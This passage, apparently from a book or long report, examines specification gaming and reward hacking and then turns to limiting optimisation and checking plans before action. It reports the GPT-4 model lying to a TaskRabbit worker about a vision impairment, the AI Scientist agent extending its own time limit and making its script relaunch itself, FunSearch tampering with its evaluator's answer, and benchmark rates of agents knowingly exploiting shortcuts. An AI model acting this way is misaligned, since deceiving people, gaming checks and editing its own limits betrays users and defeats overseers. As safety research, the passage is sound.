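Pretraining data can also steer a search away from a loophole. In Minecraft, a quirk of the recipe book can make an item appear in a player's inventory although the player has not crafted it. One team's reward counted these phantom items. Their agent, pretrained on a broad range of human play, learned to exploit the quirk and then could not make tools, because a phantom crafting table does not work. An agent pretrained only on the opening minutes of human games avoided this problem. The researchers think this is because people reliably craft real tables in those minutes. A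 broad dataset may therefore work less well than a narrow one that covers the task thoroughly.

### Network access and the evolved radio

Computing power and data help a search work through the available plans, while network access changes which plans are available. A controller confined to five household devices cannot cancel a stranger's gym class, however long it runs, because no combination of its settings does that. Once it can send requests to other computers, any request they accept becomes a possible step, and the controller's designer did not choose what they accept.

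An experiment from long before web agents makes the effect of surroundings unusually clear. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio* (2002), describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythmic signal. Engineers normally set the rhythm with a capacitor. Layzell left capacitors out and let an evolutionary algorithm connect ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. The algorithm built each candidate as a real circuit and scored it by

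*a* + *k* · (*f*min / *f*max) · (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|),

where *a* is the strength of the output, *f* its average frequency, *f*target the desired 25,000 cycles a second, and *k* a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewarded steadiness. At 60 cycles a second or below, only *a* counted. Layzell had to reward strength even when the output was mere noise, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates and the search would otherwise have had nothing to start from.

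Ten of the 20 runs produced true oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed a weak signal with an unstable frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The metal tracks on the board served as an aerial, and an open switch supplied the very high resistance that a receiver needs. The scoring program took its 20 readings over only two thousandths of a second, and the radio signals were steady for that long. A longer measurement would probably have ruled the receivers out.

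Some of the successful oscillators also depended on a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and stopped when somebody disconnected it. In earlier experiments, circuits had relied on an electrical path through the oscilloscope Layzell used to measure them, and failed when he unplugged it. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because experimenters simulate only what they think is relevant, and nobody would have thought to include the neighbouring computers.

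On the internet, a program's surroundings include other people's software and the people themselves. In a safety evaluation of GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center gave the model a budget and access to websites through a human helper. When a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots blocked the model, it had a worker from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, solve it. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Dharna and colleagues point out that the researchers had suggested hiring the worker, supplied the account and done the clicking, although the press treated the hiring as the model's own idea. The model did come up with the excuse. The case is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could have found this route by itself, but it does show that a person can be one of the means available to a program.

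### How a language-model agent searches

The algorithm that evolved the radio contained no knowledge of radio and simply altered switches and kept what scored well. An agent built on a language model starts from what it has learned. If a user asks for a lower electricity bill, its first few ideas will include night tariffs and standby power, because people have often written about them. A blind search would need a billion attempts to find what the agent may find in a dozen.

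Such an agent also learns more from each attempt than a blind search, which typically gets back a number. The agent can read "booking window closed" or "permission denied" and choose its next step accordingly. At the gym, the agent tried a cancellation and learned from the software's response that this approach was possible.

Prior knowledge rules out many bad candidates. For example, a model that associates heating with comfort is unlikely to begin with the lamp. But the same model has also learned from descriptions of security flaws, workarounds and excuses, so it can go straight to a loophole that random changes would almost never find. The loophole may already be known to other people even if the designer has never seen it.

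A second foundation-model case in *AI Finds A Way* was of this kind. The AI Scientist is a system that carries out machine-learning research from the idea to the written paper. Its builders, who include two of the collection's compilers, limited each run of its code to two hours. When an experiment ran over, the agent edited the code to extend the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it added a command that made its script relaunch itself repeatedly until it crashed. The builders noticed both changes in the code and found them easy to fix. Raising a time limit is an obvious idea to any programmer, but the builders had overlooked that the limit was in code the agent could change, so it did not restrict the search.

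Trial and error still matters for these agents. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on series of text games that contain a built-in way to cheat. The models often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they discovered the cheat. After that, they used it almost every time. A single-game test would have missed much of this behavior.

### Move 37 and the tenth dimension

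In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit", which players learn to make only on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board. AlphaGo made it on the fifth. David Silver, one of the program's developers, recalls that players thought the operator had put the stone in the wrong place. In DeepMind's London office, according to his colleague Marc Lanctot, the person explaining the match fell silent, and people there were unsure for the next hour or two how the game would go. The move proved central to AlphaGo's win.

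Silver attributes such moves to very small discoveries that accumulate over millions of games the program plays against itself. In 40 days of training, a later version, AlphaGo Zero, arrived at the standard corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which top players now study. Dharna and colleagues also cite 2023 research which found that such programs have improved people's play.

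Go is a favourable case because the written goal leaves out very little. The designers wanted AlphaGo to win under the rules, and the rules are complete. A strange move could at worst lose a game.

In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn, then a doctoral student, was using a program he had written to search for more complex forms of entanglement, in which measurements on separate particles are linked. The program assembled virtual experiments from the equipment in his laboratory, such as lasers, beam splitters and crystals, and calculated the quantum state that each would produce. When an arrangement gave a useful result, the program added it to its stock of parts. Krenn allowed it two crystals, each of which could produce a pair of photons with three possible linked states. He therefore expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement, but a week later he found that the program had reached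 ten.

Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair. In the program's arrangement, all the photons came from either the first crystal or the second, in a superposition of both possibilities, which gave the experiment an additional property to entangle. After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, he realised that the program had used a technique from a famous experiment of the early 1990s. He had not known of the technique, and nobody had connected it with this kind of entanglement. The team worked out the general principle and published it. They also found a link between quantum experiments and graph theory, and other laboratories have since observed some of the effects it predicts.

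Krenn had assumed the limit of nine but had not written it into the program. If he had added it as a sanity check, the program would have discarded its best result as an error.

### What a ban on surprise would rule out

The NetHack agent's 40% and Krenn's tenth dimension looked alike at first, because both were better than the researchers had thought possible. The researchers had to examine how each result had come about to tell them apart. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) places such solutions on a spectrum, with Move 37 at one end and a robot arm's solution to a stacking task at the other. The arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down. Krakovna and colleagues know of no objective way to separate the two kinds of solution. The search can't separate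 them either, because it uses only the score, which is high in both cases.

FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, pairs a language model that writes short programs with an evaluator that runs and scores them. Researchers used it on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line, and it led to the biggest improvement in the known lower bound in 20 years. According to Alex Novikov, a member of the team, FunSearch also produced programs that tampered with their own inputs or returned the wrong type of number. It also found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match.

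A rule that rejected every unfamiliar plan would have prevented the tampering, but it would also have ruled out the cap sets, Move 37 and Krenn's experiment. How much is lost depends on the task. In a household the loss may be small, because the best plan is often a familiar one, like charging the car at night. A user who misses some clever saving but never comes home to a cold house may be well served. In research, the rule would exclude the unfamiliar ideas that the search is meant to find.

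Developers can sometimes forbid one method and leave the rest of the search free. Researchers trained a controller to hold the plasma steady in an experimental fusion reactor, and it succeeded for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. But it used coils that served another purpose, and this put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again, so the team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it. It still controlled the plasma. This fix depended on experts recognising the danger, which they did only after the controller had run on the real reactor.

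### How common it is

Dharna and colleagues conclude that the tendency towards unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI", but their collection of 26 accounts cannot show how often it happens. They asked colleagues for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, especially ones that might seem unsafe, which excluded uneventful runs. They also do not say how many runs there were in total. The collection does show that more than one method can produce such behaviour. An evolutionary search produced a six-legged robot that moved upside down without using its feet, and reinforcement learning later produced a humanoid that slid along on its hips.

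Benchmarks give rates only for reward hacking, and those rates vary widely. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives agents tasks that involve tools, and found exploits in 0% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and in 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the highest rate. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. GPT-5.4 reward-hacked in 50.9% or 58.0% of runs, depending on the software that ran the model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 71.1% or 67.0%. Sonnet 4.6 is the direct successor to Sonnet 4.5, so although the comparison is loose because the versions differ, the difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap between their rates.

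Many of the agents in *BAITBENCH* apparently knew they were exploiting a shortcut. Two automated judges both classified 681 runs as reward hacking. A third model read the agents' explanations and classified 42.7% of these runs as cases where the agent had identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which revisits a set of simple grid-world tests, describes reward hacking as not only common but a structural consequence of having capable models optimise proxies, and denies that particular training choices cause it. Two capable models had reward hacking rates of zero, so something about them kept them from exploits that other models used. That makes the paper's view hard to accept as a claim about how often reward hacking happens, though it may still be right that no choice of training removes the possibility.

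The evidence therefore supports "commonplace" in the sense that many kinds of system do this, including recent language models, but it gives little support to the idea that any given run is likely to. The highest rates also don't measure quite what Dharna and colleagues had in mind. They come from *BAITBENCH* and *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, whose designers planted the shortcuts, so they measure how often agents take a shortcut the designers know about. Neither benchmark measures how often an agent finds one its designers missed, as the circuits did with the radio waves.

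## Why a better score can mean a worse result

The racing boat that circled for points came from the computer game CoastRunners. Most people understand the game's aim as finishing a race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei say they had assumed the score would reflect how well an agent raced. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. But on average it scored 20% more than human players, and more than a boat could score by completing the course normally.

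The score was probably a fair guide for a beginner, because a boat that hits more targets along the route is usually getting further along it. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, which is given along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards leave the best strategy unchanged if they are "potential-based", which roughly means that they depend only on the change in some measure of progress. Under such a reward, a boat that returns to its starting point loses whatever it gained on the way. In CoastRunners the boat kept its points and gained more with every lap.

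Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Several mechanisms can cause this, and some do much more harm than others.

### Variables the goal leaves out

Stuart Russell pointed out that when a goal depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values. If the user cares about one of them, the result may be very bad. This happened to the car battery in the household example.

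Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved this point as a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state has *L* attributes, and the user wants more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The written goal mentions only *J* attributes, where *J* < *L*.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the goal. The squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. The table shows one possible path from illustrative starting values.

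| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score on the written goal | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score and the true value rise together until the middle row. A designer who checked the results at that point would conclude that the goal was working and let the system continue.

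The attributes in this table stop falling at zero, so the loss is limited. The theorem covers worse cases. If a system fully optimises any continuous goal that rewards more of each attribute it mentions but leaves at least one out, the true value eventually falls below any given level, however low, provided two conditions hold. First, for every such level, the states that are both achievable and at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, something the goal leaves out must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns are the typical reason the first condition holds, since each further unit of revenue then brings less benefit for the resources it takes.

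These assumptions matter at home because a bedroom can't get much colder than the weather and a battery's charge can't fall below zero, so the theorem doesn't predict unlimited harm from a heating controller. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the goal is at its minimum there, which suggests that whatever the controller's goal leaves out will end up at its lowest level. A system with access to bank accounts and other people's records can push the things its goal omits much further down.

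The model also assumes that all the attributes compete for resources. In reality, improving one attribute sometimes improves another, as when better insulation makes a bedroom both warmer and cheaper to heat. A user whose unstated wishes are mostly related in this way would lose less than the model implies.

### What selection does to errors

A goal can cause trouble even if it leaves nothing out, because any measurement contains errors and a search favours plans whose errors happen to raise their scores. Suppose a program scores every plan by

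score = value + error,

where value and error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average, so the best of 1,000 plans scores about 1.41 × 3.24 = 4.6.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a score is real. When both terms are normal with mean 0,

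E[value | score = *s*] = *s* · Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)).

Here the two variances are equal, so only half of the program's estimate of 4.6 is value, and the user gets 2.3. With ten plans, the estimate is 2.2 and the value is 1.1. With a million, they are 6.9 and 3.4. Searching more plans widens the gap between estimate and value, but it also increases the value. However many plans are searched, the user does better on average than with a plan picked at random, which has an average value of 0.

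Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the term only when a system optimised for a proxy does worse on the true measure than some base behaviour, such as ordinary human driving. The user who gets 2.3 got less than promised but wasn't harmed.

The result is different if the errors are heavy-tailed, which means that the chance of an error larger than a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size grows. Suppose the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*, for any *x* above 1. Among 1,000 plans, the largest error is then typically about 1,400 and the second largest about 600. Nearly all the plans' values still lie between −3 and 3, so the search almost always picks the plan with the largest error. That plan's expected value is close to 0.

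In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors in the score, the expected value of the plans that reach a required score falls back to the average for all plans as that score rises. The theorem requires value and error to be independent, value to have a finite average, and very high values to be sufficiently rarer than very large errors. If the errors are independent of value and have light enough tails, and value has no upper limit, the expected value instead grows without limit.

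A hallway temperature sensor that is usually off by half a degree has light-tailed errors. If the controller can also put a lamp beside the sensor, a few plans will make its reading wrong by ten degrees or more, and a wide search will find those plans.

Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models, which are programs that learn from people's comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. When a language model wrote the answers, their scores looked light-tailed. For random strings of text, the result was ambiguous for one of the two reward models. This is moderately reassuring, but the tests measured scores, while the theorems concern errors, which nobody could observe directly. Kwa and colleagues also think value and error are probably not independent in practice.

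### The rise and fall of the true reward

With independent normal errors, the true value would always rise with the score. Gao and colleagues found experimentally that it rises and then falls. Human judgements are expensive, so they had a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, stand in for the people. They used its verdicts on pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, which served as proxies. In the simpler version of the experiment, called best-of-*n*, a language model wrote *n* answers and the proxy's favourite was kept. The large model then measured how good that answer really was. The results fitted the formula

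R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*).

R is the true reward relative to the average for unselected answers, and *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection has shifted the mix of answers from what the language model produces by itself. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, where log is the natural logarithm. α is the rate at which the true reward rises at first, and β is how quickly that rate falls as selection increases. Both depend on the proxy's size and how much data it was trained on.

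With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true reward peaks where its slope, α − 2β*d*, is zero, at *d* = α/(2β) = 2.5. The divergence there is 2.5² = 6.25, which corresponds to an *n* of about 1,400.

| Answers to choose from | *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

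The first ten answers bring most of the benefit. The true reward declines slowly after its peak and wouldn't return to zero until there were about 200 billion answers to choose from. With these numbers, searching too hard mostly wastes computing power.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. When they trained the language model by reinforcement learning, the results fitted a slightly different curve, R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*), and the divergence at the peak was much larger. They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which is true of ordinary answers, and then favour very long ones. The experiment leaves out errors that may arise when people's recorded judgements differ from what they really want.

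The early part of the curve now has a theoretical explanation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no method can gain more than σ√(2*K*) from a divergence of *K*. The gain can therefore grow at most in proportion to *d*. They also added a limit that Gao and colleagues had not pinned down, the amount of data behind the proxy. With *M* comparisons, the achievable gain grows roughly as

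√min(log *M*, *K*).

Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation brings no more benefit and may do harm. Because this limit is logarithmic, doubling the useful divergence means squaring the number of comparisons, leaving constants aside, for instance from 300,000 to 90 billion. The doubling raises the gain by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. When the comparisons were error-free, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the highest true reward. For the smallest proxy, a plain log *M* fitted almost as well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. They also report that other researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, and that combining several reward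 models reduces the harm.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition under which raising a proxy reward can never lower the true reward. The condition is that, within a given set of policies (rules for choosing actions), the two reward functions never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. If they rank any pair in opposite orders, the paper calls the functions hackable for that set.

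"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the user. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it is unhackable as long as the robot doesn't choose at random whether to clean a room. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the user would prefer to have the other two cleaned.

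Even the proxy that counts two rooms fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten. Their proxy scores are 1 and 0.9, but the user would score them 1 and 1.9.

This failure is general. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem, whose proof assumes finitely many states and actions: in any environment, if a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on that set are equivalent on it. "Contains an open set" means, roughly, that the probabilities of some policy in the set can all vary slightly in any direction without the policy leaving the set. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value, and two are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order.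 Under these conditions, a useful proxy is unhackable only if it already ranks every policy in the set as the user would.

Finite sets of policies are less restrictive. The 2026 paper also corrects a second theorem of Skalse and colleagues. The corrected version guarantees that a non-trivial, unhackable and non-equivalent proxy exists for any finite set, provided that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state) don't all lie on one line. A designer still has to find that proxy.

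The impossibility result is weaker in practice than it sounds, because a proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, including a pair that no training run would compare. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative, and leave open whether a hackable proxy could be safe with high probability or under limited optimisation.

### Whether more capable systems diverge more

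Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, the COVID response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks a hundredfold or more. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases it fell suddenly and the agents' behaviour changed, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

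In one traffic test, high average speed was the proxy for the true aim of short journeys. Small networks learned to merge a car onto a motorway with little disturbance, but larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. The many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose even though the stopped car made no progress. Tests on small networks alone would not have revealed this behaviour.

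The kind of flaw seems to matter. True reward fell for three of the four proxies that measured the wrong thing, but for only one of the four that gave the right things the wrong weights. These numbers are too small to prove much, and at least one of the falls is open to dispute. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It did worse only because the true reward included the political harm of imposing restrictions before people could see a reason for them.

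Gao and colleagues found no such effect when they compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model's true reward peaked at almost the same divergence, with about the same gap between proxy and true reward. They compared only two sizes, so any explanation is a guess. One possible reason is that the larger networks in the traffic test could carry out a new strategy, while the larger language model mainly started with better answers.

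Both studies are old, and newer measurements don't show a simple trend. In the 2026 benchmarks described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 hacked less often than the weaker DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 hacked in most of its runs on a different set of tasks. These models also differ in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ability. Aouad and colleagues varied the size of the proxy from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters and found that their formula held at every size, but they used the same model to write the answers each time. They expect over-optimisation to be worse in agents that work for long periods. That is plausible, since such agents can try more things, but the experiment didn't test it.

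### Spending spare resources on certainty

A modest goal can also lead to extreme effort. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017), a talk by the then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), borrows an example from the Disney film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and it carries on until the room is flooded. Suppose the broom's goal is worth 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. The broom cannot be certain that the cauldron is full, because the cauldron might leak or the broom might have misjudged the level, so it keeps adding water to make the probability that the cauldron is full as high as possible.

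If the probability is already 99.9% and every further bucket halves the chance of failure, the next bucket adds 0.0005, the one after that 0.00025, and so on. Each gain is tiny but positive, and the goal subtracts nothing for the extra buckets, so the broom never has a reason to stop. If the goal subtracted 0.0001 for each bucket, the broom would stop after three more. The penalty works only if it covers everything that the extra effort uses up or damages, which brings back the problem of variables the goal leaves out.

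The household controller could do the same. If it has to keep the hallway at 19 degrees and its goal no longer includes the bill, it has a reason to heat to 24 in case somebody leaves the front door open. More computing power would help it find more precautions, and more network access would let it take them in more places.

The example is a thought experiment about a system that maximises a probability. Present-day agents often stop when a job looks finished. The gym agent moved Andrew up one place and reported back, though a maximiser would have had reason to cancel the other two entries as well. But a developer who trains an agent on its success rate rewards such precautions, even if they help only slightly.

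### Limiting how hard the system optimises

If optimising too hard causes the damage, one option is to optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* lists this among the known ways to reduce the risk from badly specified goals, along with better ways of inferring the goal from people.

The obvious version is to accept any plan that scores above a threshold, and then stop. This would let the broom put down its bucket at 99.9%. But a threshold alone doesn't exclude extreme plans, which also pass it. If the errors in the score are heavy-tailed and the threshold is high, the theorem of Kwa and colleagues implies that the plans above it are worth no more on average than plans in general.

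Developers of language models often penalise KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the model from its earlier behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that in their setting this penalty had about the same effect on the true reward as stopping the training early. Kwa and colleagues show why the penalty can fail. Suppose the chance that the score overrates an answer by more than *x* is 1/*x*², so that one answer in 100 million is overrated by more than 10,000. A model that learns to give such answers once in a thousand raises its average score by about 10 or more, at a divergence of only about 0.01. By comparison, picking the better of two answers gives a divergence of 0.19. The model can therefore stay very close to its earlier behaviour while almost all its gain comes from errors in the score.

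Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest letting the user change the goal at regular intervals. A short enough run is guaranteed to help if the system wastes nothing and the goal always names what the user currently cares about most, relative to the resources it takes. In the website example, the user would add diversity to the goal before it had fallen too far. A system that may waste resources has no such guarantee. It could destroy a great deal of something the goal omits for a tiny gain, so in the worst case the user's best option is to switch it off at once. They also show that keeping everything outside the goal unchanged would prevent the loss, which is the idea behind penalties for side effects.

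Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a limit she called a quantilizer, which doesn't depend on knowing what the goal omits. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a program whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a base behaviour, such as the way a careful person would act, which chooses each action *a* with probability γ(*a*). It ranks the actions by the written goal and takes them from the top until their probabilities under the base behaviour add up to a chosen fraction *q*. It then picks one of these at random in proportion to γ, so each has probability γ(*a*)/*q* of being picked.

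Let *c*(*a*) be the harm that an action does, which the written goal may ignore completely. As long as *c* is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is

Σ(top group) (γ(*a*)/*q*) · *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) · Σ(all actions) γ(*a*) · *c*(*a*).

The inequality holds because the sum on the right includes every term on the left, plus others that cannot be negative. That sum is the expected harm of the base behaviour, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times as large.

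With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer can make any outcome at most 100 times as likely as the careful person would. If that person floods the house with a probability of one in a million, the quantilizer does so with a probability of at most one in ten thousand. The same limit closes the loophole in the KL penalty, which let the model in the example above make its rare answers 100,000 times as likely.

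The guarantee is useful only if the base behaviour is safe enough. If that behaviour causes a disaster once in 50 tries, a limit of a hundred times that risk rules nothing out. A language model trained on human writing might serve as the base, but people also write about workarounds and security flaws. The guarantee also requires that the harm depend on the action alone. If an action is harmless when a person does it occasionally but ruinous when thousands of machines do it at once, its harm under the base behaviour understates the danger. Finally, the quantilizer has to choose whole plans. If it chooses each step separately with *q* = 0.01, a three-step plan can become up to a million times as likely as under the base behaviour.

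In the earlier arithmetic, with normal errors, the limit reduces usefulness only slightly. If the base behaviour picks plans at random, the top 1% have an average score of about 3.8 and an average value of about 1.9, compared with a value of 2.3 for the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans. The limit reduces usefulness much more when hardly anybody would think of the best plan. A plan that the base behaviour would choose once in a billion tries has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of being chosen, whether it is disastrous or as useful as Krenn's tenth dimension.

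A quantilizer can also do worse than its base behaviour without breaking the limit. Suppose that ordinary households, given the four plans in the heating example, would choose A (the night tariff) 89.9% of the time, B (heating only the hallway) and C (never charging the car) 5% each, and D (the lamp) 0.1%. The written goal ranks the plans D, B, C, A, from best to worst. With *q* = 0.01, the top group consists of D's 0.1% and 0.9% from B, so the quantilizer chooses D 10% of the time and B, which leaves the bedrooms cold, 90%. With *q* = 0.5, it chooses A about 80% of the time, still less often than the households would.

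## Checking a plan before it is carried out

A quantilizer limits how often it picks a bad plan, but it does not check the plan it picks. In the last example, it chose the lamp one time in ten, and nothing would have stopped it from putting the lamp beside the sensor. Anyone who read that plan beforehand could have seen the problem. Checking a plan after the search and before the action also takes less work than repair, because there is no damage to undo yet.

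| Kind of check | What goes in | What it tests | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | A plan and a list of rules | Whether anything the plan allows would break a rule | A proof, or an example of a rule being broken |
| Prediction | A plan, the present state and a model of the world | Whether the predicted states are acceptable | A forecast, ideally with a probability |
| Approval | A description of the plan | What a person or a second model thinks of it | Yes, no, or a question |

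### One household rule

Engineers often write rules of this kind in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. A run of the household is a sequence of states, perhaps one for every minute. If φ and ψ are statements about a single state, then G φ means that φ holds in every state of the run, F φ means that φ holds in at least one state, X φ means that φ holds in the next state, and φ U ψ means that φ holds until ψ does.

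Suppose the household's rule is that at 7:00 on weekdays the car is always at least 60 percent charged. In temporal logic this becomes

G((weekday ∧ time = 7:00) → charge ≥ 60),

where ∧ means "and" and the arrow means "if … then". A plan passes only if every run it allows satisfies the formula. A single bad run is enough to reject the plan, and the checker can show the user that run as a counterexample.

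A counterexample to plan C, which never charges the car, is easy to find. The car comes home on Monday evening with 45 percent charge and still has 45 percent at 7:00 on Tuesday, so the checker rejects the plan. It passes plan A, which charges the car at night. It also passes plan B, which heats only the hallway, and plan D, which warms the sensor with a lamp, because both charge the car as usual and no rule mentions the bedrooms.

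Even plan A passes only if the checker assumes something about the driver, for example that they plug in the car by midnight. Suppose the battery holds 60 kilowatt-hours, the charger delivers 7 kilowatts, and the car comes home with 10 percent. Reaching 60 percent takes 30 kilowatt-hours, or about four hours and 17 minutes. If the driver gets home at 4:00 in the morning, the car will have only 45 percent at 7:00, whatever the controller does. The proof holds only for households where the assumption is true, and it covers only the charge at 7:00, so it would not have helped the user who had to leave for the airport at three.

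### Home automations that keep a rule

People who program their own homes usually write instructions for particular events, such as "if it begins to rain, close the window". The user probably wants the window to be closed whenever it is raining, but this instruction would not close it again if a person or another automation opened it during the rain. *AutoTap* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that lets users state what they want and works out the instructions from that.

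AutoTap's developers first asked 71 owners of smart devices for ten statements each about what should always or never be true at home. Seven templates covered nearly all the statements. Some statements were unconditional, such as that a refrigerator should always be on. Others depended on a condition, such as that a window should never be opened while the air conditioning is running. Users fill in a template from menus, and AutoTap translates it into temporal logic.

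AutoTap then draws a map of all the states the devices can be in, with an arrow for every event that leads from one state to another, and marks the part where the rule has been broken. Once a run has broken a rule of this kind, nothing that happens later can undo the violation, so no arrows lead out of the marked part. AutoTap finds every arrow that leads in and adds an instruction that immediately moves the devices to another state. For the window, it adds two instructions, which close it if rain begins while it is open or if it opens while rain is falling. Since AutoTap changes only those arrows, the window can still open in dry weather.

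In a second study, 78 people expressed household wishes either as rules of this kind, using AutoTap, or as ordinary instructions. Each person did seven of 14 tasks. AutoTap users gave a higher share of correct answers on all 14 tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on five. One task, keeping a robot vacuum from getting stuck on the drawstring of an open curtain, took two instructions but only one rule. Fewer than 5% of the people writing instructions wrote both, while over 55% of those using AutoTap got the rule right.

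A common mistake was to state that the open curtain and the running vacuum should "always occur together". AutoTap would have enforced this by starting the vacuum whenever somebody opened the curtain. The proof would have been correct, but the result would have been the opposite of what the user wanted.

The 78 participants produced 158 correct sets of rules, and AutoTap found working instructions for 157 of them. It failed on the one that required the oven door to be closed and locked whenever a certain person was in the kitchen, because that takes two actions and AutoTap adds only one at a time. It also repaired 23 of 25 programs to which Zhang and colleagues had added errors. In the other two, the thermostat was never supposed to exceed 80 degrees Fahrenheit, but the faulty instruction set it to 81 whenever the temperature was higher than 80, and so kept triggering itself. When two rules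 contradict each other, AutoTap reports that no set of instructions can satisfy both.

These are good results for devices that respond immediately. The car is harder because no single action at 7:00 can raise its battery from 45 to 60 percent, and AutoTap does not allow for actions that take time or fail to finish. A checker for the car must reason several hours ahead.

### Looking up the facts before approving

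A clear rule can still be hard to apply when the checker lacks some fact about the system, which is common in large computer networks. An administrator types a request such as "allow the engineering computers to reach the project server during business hours", and software turns it into settings. Before the settings take effect, something has to check them against existing security policies.

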